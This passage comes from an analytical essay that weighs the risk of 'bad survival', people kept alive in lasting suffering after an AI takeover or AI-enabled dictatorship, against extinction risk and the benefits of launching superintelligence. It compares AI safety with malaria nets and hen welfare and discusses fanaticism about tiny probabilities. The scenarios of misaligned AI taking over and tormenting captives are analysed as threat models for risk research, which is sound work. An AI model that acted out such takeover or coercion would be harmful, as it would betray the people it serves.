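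Bostrom also assumes in his models that everyone gets the longer life. One reader asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires got it. Average life expectancy across eight billion people would rise by less than five hours, and even a tiny risk of extinction would outweigh that gain. In a less extreme case, a tenth of humanity might live for 1,400 years after a successful launch while the rest keep their ordinary 40. With *x* at 10% and *s* at 100, the break-even *h* falls from 0.86% to about 0.08%. An unequal launch is therefore harder to justify, and it may be more likely to produce rulers whom nobody can restrain.

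### Children born later

The three-outcome model counts only people alive at the start. If bad survival lasted centuries, other people could be born into captivity. Presentists would leave them out, but those who accept the asymmetry would count the suffering of people born into captivity without counting the happiness of children born after a successful launch.

If one child is later born for every present captive and suffers for just as long, the combined risk becomes *x* + (1 + 2*s*)*h*. With *x* at 10% and *s* at 10, the break-even *h* then falls from 7.9% to 4.1%. With nine such children for every captive, it falls to 0.86%. These children might never exist, since a captor interested only in particular people would have no reason to let its captives reproduce, but an AI that valued the survival of the human species might make them do so.

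The asymmetry doesn't always favour delay. Without superintelligence, some children will keep being born into short lives of severe pain, possibly for thousands of years. Anyone who counts miserable new lives has to count these, and a successful launch could prevent them. Extinction would also prevent them, so a strict version of the asymmetry makes *x* look less bad too. Its overall effect depends on whether more misery would come from bad survival or from ordinary life continuing as it is.

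One of Bostrom's readers, who gives priority to reducing suffering, thought civilisation was already in such poor shape that a large gamble on AI might make sense for people with other values. The reader argued that this makes launching AI even less appealing to someone focused on suffering. A badly run civilisation is presumably more likely to end up with a cruel ruler or a careless launch.

### Other replies about speed

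Bostrom's argument for speed predates his 2026 paper and appears in *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of his earlier book. Most objections to the paper reject its person-affecting view. One reader, habryka, compared that view to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill everyone in the way of a goal. He added that every past generation could have used it to gamble humanity's future on a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete ethics, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible one.

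Including *h* gives an objection to launching soon that doesn't depend on future generations. If bad survival is likely enough, people who care only about themselves should also want to wait, or not to launch at all. The reader focused on suffering similarly argued that critics shouldn't concede that a person-affecting view favours acceleration. Even in Bostrom's models, waiting several years is best under many assumptions.

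Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that people care about things QALYs leave out, such as living in a world they understand. He also thought the comparison with risky surgery treats the patient's own preferences as irrelevant and leaves the decision to a social planner. Bostrom answered that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final choice. But eight billion people can't choose separately whether to launch advanced AI, because a launch would affect everyone.

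Haggstrom wants a solid majority to consent before anyone launches. He expects some defenders to say that people are confused about their own preferences and would favour a rapid launch if they thought clearly. He regards this as a form of paternalism, which he doesn't support when the result could be a 95% chance that everyone dies. Overruling people about torment would be even harder to defend, since there is no agreed value of *s* to correct them with.

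Even a vote might not settle whether to launch, because a majority could approve a launch that most estimates based on averages would reject, and the minority could not opt out. Suppose that *x* is 10% and *h* is 0.5%, and that 70% of people judge bad survival to have a severity of 10 while 30% put it at 1,000. The launch is worth 1,183 years to each person in the majority, who would vote for it, and −5,747 years to each person in the minority. The average is about −900 years.

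Some readers defended rapid AI development more strongly than Bostrom did. One argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another reader replied that a delayed cure is a forgone benefit, not a harm. The first answered that a government that forcibly stops AI companies from finding cures harms people, just as someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head harms the patient. The first reader also admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

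This dispute matters for bad survival if inflicting a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. Disease kills the people who die during a delay, whereas the victims of bad survival would suffer because someone launched the system. A person who accepts that moral distinction should want *h* to be well below the break-even value before a launch, though someone who thinks a forced pause is itself a harm has less reason to want that margin.

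Several readers also doubted that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or *cryonics*, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would justify a longer wait. One reader complained that Bostrom calculates the effect of such progress without estimating how likely it is. If ordinary medicine raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 100, more of the people alive today would live until a safer launch. With *x* at 20%, *s* at 100 and both risks again falling by a tenth each year, the best delay would then rise from 0.7 to 8.6 years without bad survival, and from 4.6 to 12.5 years if *h* were 0.1%.

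## Would counting them change which work does most for people alive today?

Few people will have a say in when superintelligence is launched, but any donor can choose between AI safety, malaria nets and campaigns against factory farming. AI safety ranked well ahead of malaria nets in the 2022 comparison, but work to prevent extinction ranked behind the best global health charities in Lewis's estimate. Both estimates leave out bad survival. Including it favours AI safety only if the work makes bad survival less likely, and some safety work could make it more likely.

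### AI safety and malaria nets

Suppose that safety work lowers *x* and *h* in the same proportion, so that a programme that removes a hundredth of one risk also removes a hundredth of the other. Compared with an estimate that counts only deaths, the value of the work rises by a factor of

1 + (*h*/*x*) × (loss from bad survival ÷ loss from death).

Suppose *x* is 10%, *h* is 0.1%, and bad survival lasts 1,400 years for someone who would otherwise have had 40 good years. She loses 40 good years if she dies and the equivalent of 40 + 1,400 × *s* good years if she survives badly. If the severity *s* is 10, bad survival is 351 times as bad as death and a hundredth as likely, so the multiplier is 1 + 351/100, or about 4.5.

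Malaria nets are the benchmark. In *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the charity evaluator GiveWell describes its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. If each child who is saved lives another sixty years, the grant costs roughly $70 per year of life.

| | Multiplier | 2022 comparison, per life | Lewis's estimate, per life-year |
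|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 1 | $375 | $9,200 |
| *s* = 1 | 1.4 | $280 | $6,800 |
| *s* = 10 | 4.5 | $83 | $2,000 |
| *s* = 100 | 36 | $10 | $260 |
| Malaria nets | | $4,500 | $70 |

Counting these outcomes changes neither ranking, even at a severity of *s* = 100. In the 2022 comparison, AI safety is twelve times as cost-effective as nets without them and 432 times at *s* = 100. On Lewis's estimate, AI safety is about 130 times behind without them and still almost four times behind at *s* = 100. It would draw level at a severity of nearly 400.

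The result for Lewis is sensitive to the cost per life-year and the ratio of *h* to *x*. At the low end of the cost range, $1,500 per life-year, a severity of 100 brings the cost down to $42, which is less than nets cost. The table keeps *h* at a hundredth of *x*, but Lewis put the chance of extinction this century at only 1%. If all of that came from AI and *h* were still 0.1%, the multiplier at *s* = 100 would be 351 and the cost would fall to $26.

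The two estimates differ mainly over how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. One reader of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* suggested that an extra $1 billion could remove a hundredth of a 10% risk, which comes to $125 per life. Lewis's average is about $300,000 per life. That difference is far larger than any in the multiplier column, and no experiment has narrowed it.

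The evidence on nets is much better. GiveWell found from 2023–24 survey data that earlier campaigns in the Congo had reduced child deaths by roughly as much as it had predicted. The middle half of GiveWell's range for the new grant spans a factor of about four. DiGiovanni's *No, longtermism is not redundant* argues that nobody has made a compelling case that, counting only near-term effects, the next dollar for alignment competes with GiveWell's charities or with work against factory farming.

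Bad survival can decide the ranking for someone who thinks, like Epicurus, that death doesn't harm the person who dies. The Happier Lives Institute (2023) valued each life saved by malaria nets at between 20 and 267 WELLBYs, depending on the view of death and the neutral point. The lowest figure is almost exactly the sum of its values for higher incomes and for the grief families avoid, with nothing for the child's own life. At the institute's cost of $2,941 per life, the lowest figure works out to about $147 per WELLBY.

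On the same view, the case for AI safety depends on *h*. Removing a hundredth of a 0.1% risk spares 80,000 people in expectation, at $37,500 each if the programme costs $3 billion, as in the 2022 comparison. Suppose each of them would have spent 1,400 years two points below neutral, the lowest possible life satisfaction score if the neutral point is 2. AI safety then costs about $13 per WELLBY, far less than nets. If the misery would have lasted only 40 years, AI safety costs about $470 per WELLBY, which is more than nets.

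### The future of a child saved from malaria

The multiplier of 36 treats the two sides of the comparison differently. A child whom a net saves from malaria may still be alive when superintelligence arrives, and would then face *x* and *h* like everyone else. Suppose she has sixty good years ahead if nothing goes wrong, and that *s* is 100. Her expected future is

0.899 × 60 − 0.001 × 140,000 ≈ −86 years.

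Taken literally, this means that saving her from malaria harms her. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the assumptions behind it are one-sided, because they have medicine keep captives alive for 1,400 years but do nothing for people who are free. If a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 good years, her expected future is about 1,119 years, and saving her is worth far more than the usual estimates imply.

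Including those long good lives also shrinks the multiplier from 36 to 2. Someone who dies in the catastrophe then loses 1,400 years instead of 40, so bad survival at *s* = 100 is only 101 times as bad as death. In the 2022 comparison, AI safety would be about 13 times as cost-effective as nets if bad survival is left out and about 30 times if it is counted.

The right multiplier depends on what the safety work achieves. If it persuades people not to build a dangerous system, people alive today keep their ordinary 40 years, and bad survival makes a large difference to the value of the work. If it turns a launch that would have failed into one that succeeds, most of its value comes from the long lives it makes possible.

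Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026) adjusts the value of saving a child in the opposite direction. A child saved at two who dies in an AI catastrophe at four has gained two years instead of 58. Hazem also gives the donation only a tenth of its value if AI goes well, because AI would soon have ended malaria anyway. The first adjustment is sound, but the second seems wrong for most of these children, because a child who dies of malaria this year can't benefit from a cure that arrives in ten years.

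### When preventing extinction does harm

So far, safety work has reduced both risks together. But some work might save people from extinction only to leave a few of them in bad survival. Let *f* be the fraction of the probability moved out of extinction that ends up there, and suppose the rest goes to good lives of the same length, *T* years. Each unit of probability moved is then worth

(1 − *f*) × *T* − *f* × *s* × *T* = *T* × [1 − (1 + *s*)*f*].

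The work does harm when *f* is greater than 1/(1 + *s*), which is 50% at a severity of 1, 9% at 10, and 1% at 100. These limits change a great deal if good lives and bad survival differ in length.

| Severity (*s*) | Both last 1,400 years | Good lives last 40, bad survival 1,400 | Good lives last 1,400, bad survival 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.8% | 97% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.28% | 78% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.03% | 26% |

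The $3 billion programme in the 2022 comparison saves eight million lives in expectation. Suppose a fifth of those people, 1.6 million, end up in bad survival at a severity of 10, and the other 6.4 million live well for as long. The good lives add up to about 9 billion years, but the suffering counts as a loss of more than 22 billion good years.

Nobody has estimated *f*, but the illustrative figures for AI takeovers give a rough range. In the middle column, 5% of survivors have lives below neutral and 30% of those lives stay that way for a long time, so *f*, the share of survivors who suffer for long, is 1.5%. Suppose safety work only turned a takeover that kills everyone into one that people survive, and every survivor who didn't suffer for long lived long and well. The work would then do more harm than good if the severity were above about 66. That threshold falls to just over 7 with the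 higher figures, where *f* is 12%, and rises to about 1,000 with the lower ones, where *f* is 0.1%.

These limits are too generous if the other survivors get only ordinary lives on a damaged planet. The argument applies most directly to proposals for giving a misaligned AI some small reason to spare us, because they are meant to change only who survives a takeover. The first column fits work that prevents takeover much better, since the people it saves would mostly stay free.

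### Alignment that stops halfway

*When is AI safety research harmful* sets out an argument that giving an AI goals close to those of kind, sensible people is worse than giving it entirely different goals, so safety research could do harm by producing a near miss. The essay also describes how safety research could do harm by making AIs better at doing what people want, which makes companies more likely to deploy them. If safety is very hard, a system that seems safe enough to deploy probably isn't.

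But a harmful middle stage doesn't by itself make research a bad bet, because the researchers might get past it. Suppose that an AI with no regard for people kills everyone and that a fully aligned one gives everyone 1,400 good years. A half-aligned AI gives 90% of people the same 1,400 years and leaves 10% in bad survival for just as long, at a severity of 10. The half-aligned AI is worth −140 years to the average person, which is worse than extinction. Now suppose that a research programme either succeeds fully, with probability *p*, or gets stuck halfway. It does good on average if

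1,400 × *p* > 140 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 9%.

So a 10% chance of finishing is enough. At a severity of 100, the half-aligned AI is worth −12,740 years and the programme needs a 90% chance of finishing. A donor who takes extreme severities seriously should give much more weight to whether a line of research can be finished before anyone deploys the system, and much less to whether it makes current systems somewhat better behaved.

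Some people doubt that safety work helps even when extinction is the only concern. Replying to Hazem, Yudkowsky wrote that the hard part is having a positive effect at all, since it is easy to encourage false hope. Another reader thought that much past safety research had been harmful because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. A third pointed to the default settings in a model built by the research group Rethink Priorities, which give a small alignment project a 96.4% chance of making no difference and, if it does make one, a 30% chance of making things worse.

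The possibility of bad survival adds to these doubts, but the case for a high *f* is weaker than the case for a high chance of wasted effort, since an AI that cares whether people live would probably also care how they live. For ordinary alignment research, *f* could well be far below 1%. Still, a donor can't assume that *f* is zero because the research lowers *x*.

### Misuse and the worst outcomes

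Even complete success at alignment raises the chance of cruel rulers. Suppose an obedient superintelligence leads to a lasting dictatorship 5% of the time. If the dictator torments one person in ten, *f* is 0.5% and alignment does harm on average at severities above about 200. If the dictator torments one person in ten thousand, that threshold rises to about 200,000.

Work on misuse, such as preventing secret control of AI systems or training them to refuse to help with a coup, would lower this part of *f*. That would make alignment research more valuable, because the people whom alignment saves from extinction would be less likely to live under a tyrant. If the two kinds of work depend on each other in this way, funding only the one that looks cheaper per life saved could be a mistake.

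To compare them directly, assume that good lives and bad survival both last 1,400 years. A percentage point of *h* is then worth 1 + *s* percentage points of *x*. Removing a given share of *h* does more good than removing the same share of *x* if

(1 + *s*) × *h* > *x*.

With *x* at 10% and *h* at 0.1%, this requires a severity above 99. At a severity of 10, work aimed only at bad survival has to remove about nine times as large a share of its risk per dollar as work on extinction does. That is possible, because far fewer people have worked on bad survival, and the first projects in a neglected area are often the cheapest.

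A still narrower kind of work is meant to rule out particular disasters without solving alignment. Developers could check that no late update can reverse the sign of an AI's goals, or avoid training methods that reward spite. If Kokotajlo's estimate of 1 in 30,000 for the reversed goal is right, removing that risk at *s* = 100 is worth as much as lowering *x* by a third of a percentage point, which would cost about $10 billion at the prices in the 2022 comparison. At *s* = 1, the equivalent reduction in *x* would cost about $200 million. Carefully checking an update presumably costs far less than either.

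That makes such checks look extremely cost-effective, but a donor may have little to add, because every developer already wants to avoid a reversed goal, which would make a system useless to them too. Outside money probably matters more where developers have no such incentive, such as working out how AIs that serve rival countries could avoid carrying out threats against each other's populations.

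### What a donor could say to someone at risk of malaria

All these calculations add up gains across people. Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, object to that. They think an act is wrong if we couldn't justify it to others, and that each person can complain only on her own behalf. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks in a transmitter room during the World Cup final. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes and annoy millions of viewers. Scanlon concludes that we should free Jones anyway, because the viewers' complaints don't add up and none of them is nearly as strong as his.

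Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (2023), by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, applies this reasoning to charity (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation). In its argument, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much an act would improve her life in expectation. For example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people have a 1% chance each, and we can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average, and helping Amy would save half a life. But Amy's claim is fifty times as strong as any one of theirs, so contractualists would probably help her.

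Nets are like helping Amy because they give some people a fairly large reduction in their risk of death, while work against extinction gives everyone a very small one. Fischer and his collaborator concede that AI work would be the better choice if the risk of extinction were high enough and a donor could reduce it enough, but they doubt that most people hold views like that.

Suppose we can either lower one person's chance of 50 years of torture followed by death from 0.0002 to 0.0001, or lower another person's chance of dying immediately from 0.2 to 0.1. Rethink Priorities finds it plausible that the first person has the stronger claim, although the reduction in her risk is a thousand times smaller. If each would otherwise have had 40 good years, that judgement implies a severity of about 800, higher than any in the table of multipliers.

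Even so, Fischer and his collaborator prefer malaria nets to work on s-risks. They argue that torment on that scale would require a very specific kind of misalignment, in an AI with great power and the ability to cause suffering far worse than death. They add that contractualists may ignore a harm once its probability is low enough, as they would ignore a papercut when someone else's life is at stake. They ask us to imagine telling a child that we didn't protect her from malaria because we preferred to reduce, very slightly, a tiny chance that future people will suffer under a malicious AI.

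That last appeal is less persuasive for bad survival than for s-risks in general, because the people at risk are alive now, including the child. A donor could tell her that the money lowers her own chance of something far worse than malaria. She might reasonably answer that she is much more likely to suffer from malaria.

The GiveWell grant allows a rough test of how strong her answer is. In the Congo, malaria kills about 0.88% of children under five each year, so a net can lower a young child's annual risk of death by at most that much. At the prices in the 2022 comparison, spending the same $276 million on AI safety would lower everyone's risk of extinction by about 1 in 11,000. Counting only deaths, the child's claim to a net is therefore up to 96 times as strong as anyone's claim to safety work. It is at most 48 times as strong with a multiplier of 2, and less than three times as strong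 with a multiplier of 36.

A contractualist should clearly choose nets if the child's claim is 48 times as strong as each person's claim to safety work, but the number of people might matter if it is only three times as strong. Fischer and his collaborator allow a contractualist to help a thousand people who each have a 49% chance of dying instead of one person with a 50% chance. Eight billion claims, each a third as strong as the child's, could perhaps outweigh hers in the same way, though the theory has no exact threshold for how close in strength they must be. If safety work costs as much as Lewis's average implies, the child's claim is thousands of times as strong.

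In a reply to a reader, one of the two conceded that if a malicious AI were likely enough to keep people alive and make them suffer, it could straightforwardly follow that work to prevent this beats all other work, but gave no threshold for that likelihood. A contractualist can't set the threshold from the total suffering at stake alone, and has to compare one person's risk from AI with another person's risk from malaria.

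Scanlon himself judged principles by how they turn out for people, not by people's prospects beforehand. The difference could matter if a ruler would torment one person in ten thousand. Beforehand, everyone's risk is slight, so nobody has a strong claim. But if the ruler takes power, the people tormented will have a very strong complaint, however small their chance of being chosen was. Rethink Priorities cites an argument by Curran that this version of contractualism also favours helping needy people now over reducing extinction risk. It is harder to say whether it favours helping them over preventing torment, because one torment victim's complaint could be much stronger than that of someone who dies of malaria.

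### Animals that may already live below neutral

A donor who cares about near-term effects may also care about animals, and many farmed animals may already be living something like the bad survival that is possible for humans. One set of estimates puts a year in a conventional battery cage at −1.79 for a hen, where 1 is a year in full health, and a year in a cage-free barn at −0.80. Moving from cage to barn therefore removes more than half of the harm but still leaves her below neutral. Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens* likewise concludes that cage-free hens are better off than caged ones but still suffer significant pain, partly because farmers breed them to lay so many eggs.

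In the 2022 comparison, animal welfare work was slightly less cost-effective than AI safety, and even a multiplier of 1.4 widens the gap. But a more recent estimate puts cage-free campaigns at 462 times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities. By that estimate, they are as cost-effective as AI safety at a severity of 100, which gives a multiplier of 36, and about eight times as cost-effective at a severity of 10. *From an altruistic cause prioritization perspective, existential risk seems to require longtermism* similarly argues that work against factory farming looks much more cost-effective in the near term than work on existential risk.

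Estimates for animals depend on guesses about pain at least as much as *s* does. *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* cut one guess, the intensity of disabling pain, to a tenth of its earlier value. The economist Julian Jamison had pointed out that fairly small changes to such guesses could make farmed animals' lives positive overall. If their lives were positive, better conditions would still help them, but campaigns that reduce their number would no longer prevent lives worse than nothing.

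A donor who raises *s* for human captives also has to reconsider the estimate for hens. The most common reason to set *s* high is that extreme pain counts for far more than ordinary suffering, and injured hens may feel extreme pain too. The estimates for caged hens already assume that less than a second of excruciating pain is as bad as a day of milder pain. If the donor uses weights like these for people, the values for both causes are very large, and AI safety gains much less from the change than the multiplier suggests.

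Views about who counts also change how much a campaign for farmed chickens is worth. Chickens on farms live from about 40 days to two years, and farmers usually introduce reforms with the next flock. A strict presentist would give almost no value to a campaign that takes three years to succeed, because none of the hens it helps exist yet. A donor who accepts the asymmetry would count the hens' suffering in full, and so would a donor who only doubts predictions about the far future, because the campaign would succeed within three years.

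Counting animals also complicates the value of preventing extinction. A reader of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argued that if most farmed and wild animals have bad lives, a disaster that killed them along with us could prevent enough suffering to outweigh the loss of human lives. Lewis replied that farming may reduce the total number of animals by destroying wild habitat. If only humans died out, wildlife might then spread and continue for another hundred million years, which would be very bad if most wild lives are miserable. Lewis was unsure even whether counting animals would raise or lower the value of preventing extinction.

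DiGiovanni, a suffering-focused researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubts that near-term reasoning will lead people who prioritize preventing suffering to AI safety. Someone who mainly wants a large, happy future can fund work against extinction, which also protects people alive today. In *No, longtermism is not redundant*, DiGiovanni points out that suffering-focused people have no such overlap, and considers s-risks that affect beings in the near future highly unlikely. A suffering-focused donor might fund s-risk research to help beings in the distant future and hen welfare campaigns to help those in the present.

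A large enough *h* would bring the two together. At 0.1%, the $3 billion programme spares one person from bad survival for every $37,500, and at 1 in 30,000, one for every $1.1 million. Lewis's reader quoted a figure from Animal Charity Evaluators that about $9,600 could save more than 100,000 animals from factory farming. A suffering-focused donor would therefore weigh one person's possible centuries of misery against the lives of roughly 390,000 farmed animals at the higher *h*, and more than 11 million at the lower.

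## Should a small probability of extreme suffering decide the answer?

When an estimate multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, a bad enough outcome can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. Suppose *h*, the probability of bad survival, is one in a billion and the severity *s* is 100. If the suffering lasts 1,400 years, the average person's expected loss is a little over an hour of good life. If a captor could prolong it for thirteen billion years, the expected loss is 1,300 good years, which is more than Bostrom's average person gains from a launch with a 10% risk of extinction.

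Philosophers call this kind of conclusion *fanaticism*. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that, for any modest good and any chance, however tiny, that chance of a large enough good is better than the modest good for certain. The version that matters for bad survival is about losses, and Russell (2021) calls it Negative Fanaticism in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. On this view, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is a larger finite loss so bad that we should accept the first for certain rather than risk the second at that probability. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, asks whether we should accept any finite loss for certain to avoid a tiny probability of a large enough loss.

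Some trades of this kind are sensible. In Russell's example, Kayla has a cough that is almost certainly from an allergy, but she misses her mother's birthday because there is a small chance that she would give her grandfather Covid-19. A fanatic thinks such trades are worthwhile however small the chance is, as long as the stakes are high enough.

Many of the figures for bad survival are not that small. In one study that Wilkinson cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, which looks like a plain mistake. The middle illustrative figure for *h*, 1 in 670, is about a seventh of that chance. Someone can reject fanaticism and still think a risk of this size matters. The dispute over fanaticism becomes important when *h* is one in a million or a billion and the case for acting depends on an enormous *s* or length of time.

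### Why fanaticism is hard to reject

Fanaticism follows from small steps that each seem sensible, even though it sounds absurd. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so she accepts them all. After 50,000 swaps, her chance of a very long life is less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

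The argument also works for suffering. Suppose a woman faces less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long torment. She can cut its length to a tenth by accepting a probability about 0.1% higher, which seems clearly better. If she keeps making this trade, she ends up with one year of torment for certain.

To avoid this result, she has to either refuse at least one trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement, which they call non-transitivity. They think timidity is especially hard to defend for suffering, because at some point she must refuse to make the torment vastly shorter in return for a very slightly higher risk of it.

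Wilkinson argues that anyone who refuses to let a small probability of extreme suffering decide the answer faces a dilemma. Suppose that a year of misery for certain is never worth accepting to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, however bad the outcome. If a single day of misery is worth accepting to avoid some torment at those odds, then making both the day and the torment 365 times as bad changes the answer, although the two choices have the same structure. If even a second of misery is not worth accepting, there must be two almost identical probabilities between one in a billion and certainty such that centuries of torment at the lower one would be no worse than a moment's discomfort at the higher one.

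Timid views can also make our choices depend on events that we can't affect. If there is a limit to how bad the world can be, and past suffering has already brought the world close to it, preventing torment today matters less. How much we should spend on AI safety might then depend on how much people suffered in ancient Egypt.

Counting only people alive today does not avoid fanaticism. Wilkinson notes that narrow person-affecting views also lead to it when combined with expected value. The number of people is fixed at about eight billion, but each person's suffering has no fixed length or severity.

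### Why it is hard to accept

The best-known case against fanaticism is *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by Bostrom (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and claims to have magic powers. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger could and would keep any promise he made. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

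In another version, the mugger threatens to torture simulated people. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggests committing in advance to ignoring all threats. That could help against an AI that takes hostages, but not against a misaligned AI that hurts people by mistake, because in that case no one is trying to influence us. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) claims no magical powers and relies instead on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it.

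Fanatics also have trouble with gambles that put no upper limit on suffering. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. A captive suffers for two years if this happens on the first toss, four years if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one year to the expected suffering, which is therefore infinite. This makes the gamble worse than any of its possible results, so the captive should be relieved whatever happens. Beckstead and Thomas show that similar gambles cause trouble for every fanatical view, including those that reject expected value.

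They also show that fanatics become obsessed with infinite outcomes. If a tiny chance of some finite torment is worse than a ruined life, the same chance of endless torment must be worse still. Few choices have exactly zero chance of leading to endless torment, so that possibility could decide almost everything a fanatic does.

Russell thinks that two leading arguments for fanaticism fail. One relies on the principle that events in a distant galaxy should make no difference to our choices if our choices don't affect them. This principle leads to a contradiction, even though it seems obvious. Suppose one lottery creates 2 happy lives if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on, while a second lottery creates one life fewer in each case. The first is clearly better, so by the principle, running the first both here and in the distant galaxy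 should also be better than running the second in both places. But one extra coin can be used to link the two copies of the second lottery so that together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of the first.

The introductory guide *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains that a weaker principle, which covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, still supports fanaticism. Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true and finds all the consistent views very strange. Fanaticism's absurdity therefore doesn't refute it, but the arguments for it are not strong enough for a one-in-a-billion risk to decide what governments or donors should do.

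### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

One way to avoid fanaticism is *bounded utility*, which limits how much any outcome can count. Suppose that no fate can count as worse than losing 10,000 good years. The expected loss from bad survival is then at most about five minutes if *h* is one in a billion, four months if it is 1 in 30,000, and 15 years if it is 1 in 670. The limit makes the most far-fetched risks negligible, but the others can still matter.

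The drawback of a limit is that more suffering hardly matters once someone is near it. Beckstead and Thomas show this for happiness, and their example can be reversed. One gamble gives ten billion years of misery if a coin lands heads and an hour of happiness if it lands tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ years of misery for heads and an hour and one second of happiness for tails. If ten billion years of misery is already close enough to the limit, the extra second of happiness counts for more than all the extra misery, so the second gamble is better, which is very hard to believe.

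Limiting utility can also lead us to choose options that are worse for some people and better for no one, if the limit applies to the sum of everyone's welfare (Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). The limit is also arbitrary, because no evidence favours 10,000 good years over 10 million. At a probability of 1 in 30,000, choosing the higher limit would raise the maximum expected loss from four months to 333 years.

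### Ignoring very small probabilities

The other popular solution is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter in 1714. In its simplest form, this rule gives different answers depending on how finely we divide up the possible outcomes. If *h* is 1 in 30,000 and there are a hundred equally likely ways for bad survival to happen, each has a probability of 1 in 3 million. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the rule counts the risk if we treat it as one outcome but ignores it if we treat it as a hundred.

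Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by grouping outcomes by how good or bad they are. The new version ignores the worst outcomes if their *total* probability is below the threshold, except to break ties, and does the same for the best outcomes. But it still treats risks just above and just below the threshold completely differently. Kokotajlo puts the probability of a reversed goal between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300,000. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 falls within that range, so a slight change of opinion could determine whether the rule counts or ignores the worst thing that might happen to anyone.

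Small risks also add up. Suppose developers install 10,000 updates to powerful AI systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance of reversing a system's goal. If they ignore each risk because it is too small, they accept a total risk of about 1%.

Defenders of a threshold argue that people can't calculate with perfect precision, so a sensible rule has to let them round a tiny probability down to zero. Wilkinson replies that the same reasoning would let them round down slightly larger probabilities, and then larger ones again, until they could ignore any probability.

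Russell mentions a permissive theory of risk, advocated by Tarsney, under which rational people can use different utility scales. Two people could then agree on *h* and *s* and still reasonably disagree about whether the risk should determine the launch decision.

### What risk aversion does

A cautious person might expect risk aversion to be a reason to disregard far-fetched possibilities, but for bad outcomes it does the opposite. In Lara Buchak's theory, which Beckstead and Thomas describe, a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. She uses a function *r* that turns the probability of doing at least a certain amount better into a weight. When there are only two outcomes, and the better one has probability *p*, a gamble is worth

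*r*(*p*) × (value of the better outcome) + [1 − *r*(*p*)] × (value of the worse one).

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. A simple risk-averse choice is *r*(*p*) = *p*².

Suppose a launch has a 99.9% chance of giving someone 1,400 good years and a 0.1% chance of giving them 1,400 years of bad survival at *s* = 100, which is worth −140,000 years. The expected value is 1,259 years. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the good outcome gets a weight of 0.999² = 0.998 and the bad one gets about 0.002, twice its probability, so the launch is worth 1,117 years. If the launch also has a 10% chance of killing everyone, this much risk aversion lowers the break-even value of *h* from 0.86% to 0.39%.

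Risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, which conflicts with ignoring them when they are improbable. Buchak's theory also allows fanaticism, because if losses have no upper limit, a large enough one can dominate the decision at any fixed weight above zero.

A donor may also be risk-averse about whether her own money achieves anything. This favours malaria nets, which will probably save lives, over a gift to AI safety, which will probably make no difference. But this kind of risk aversion is about the donor's own effect, not about how badly things could go for people, and someone at risk of torment has no reason to care which donor prevents it.

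### When *h* could be almost anything

Few people could defend a single value of *h*. With *x* at 10% and *s* at 100, a launch is worth 1,256 years to the average person if *h* is 1 in 40,000, 1,049 years if it is 1 in 670, and −4,178 years if it is 1 in 26, compared with 40 years for not launching.

Someone who thinks the three figures are equally likely should use their average, about 1 in 75, as her probability. The launch is then worth −624 years, even though the middle figure alone would favor launching. Nearly all of the average comes from the highest figure. If the other two figures are equally likely, launching is worthwhile only if she gives the highest less than about a fifth of the weight.

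She might instead keep the whole range of values rather than average them. Under a permissive rule, she may choose any option that is best for some value in the range. Launching is best at the two lower values and not launching is best at the highest, so she may do either. Under a stricter rule, one option is better only if it is better at every value, so the two are unranked. Both rules reflect how little anyone knows, but neither helps her decide whether to launch.

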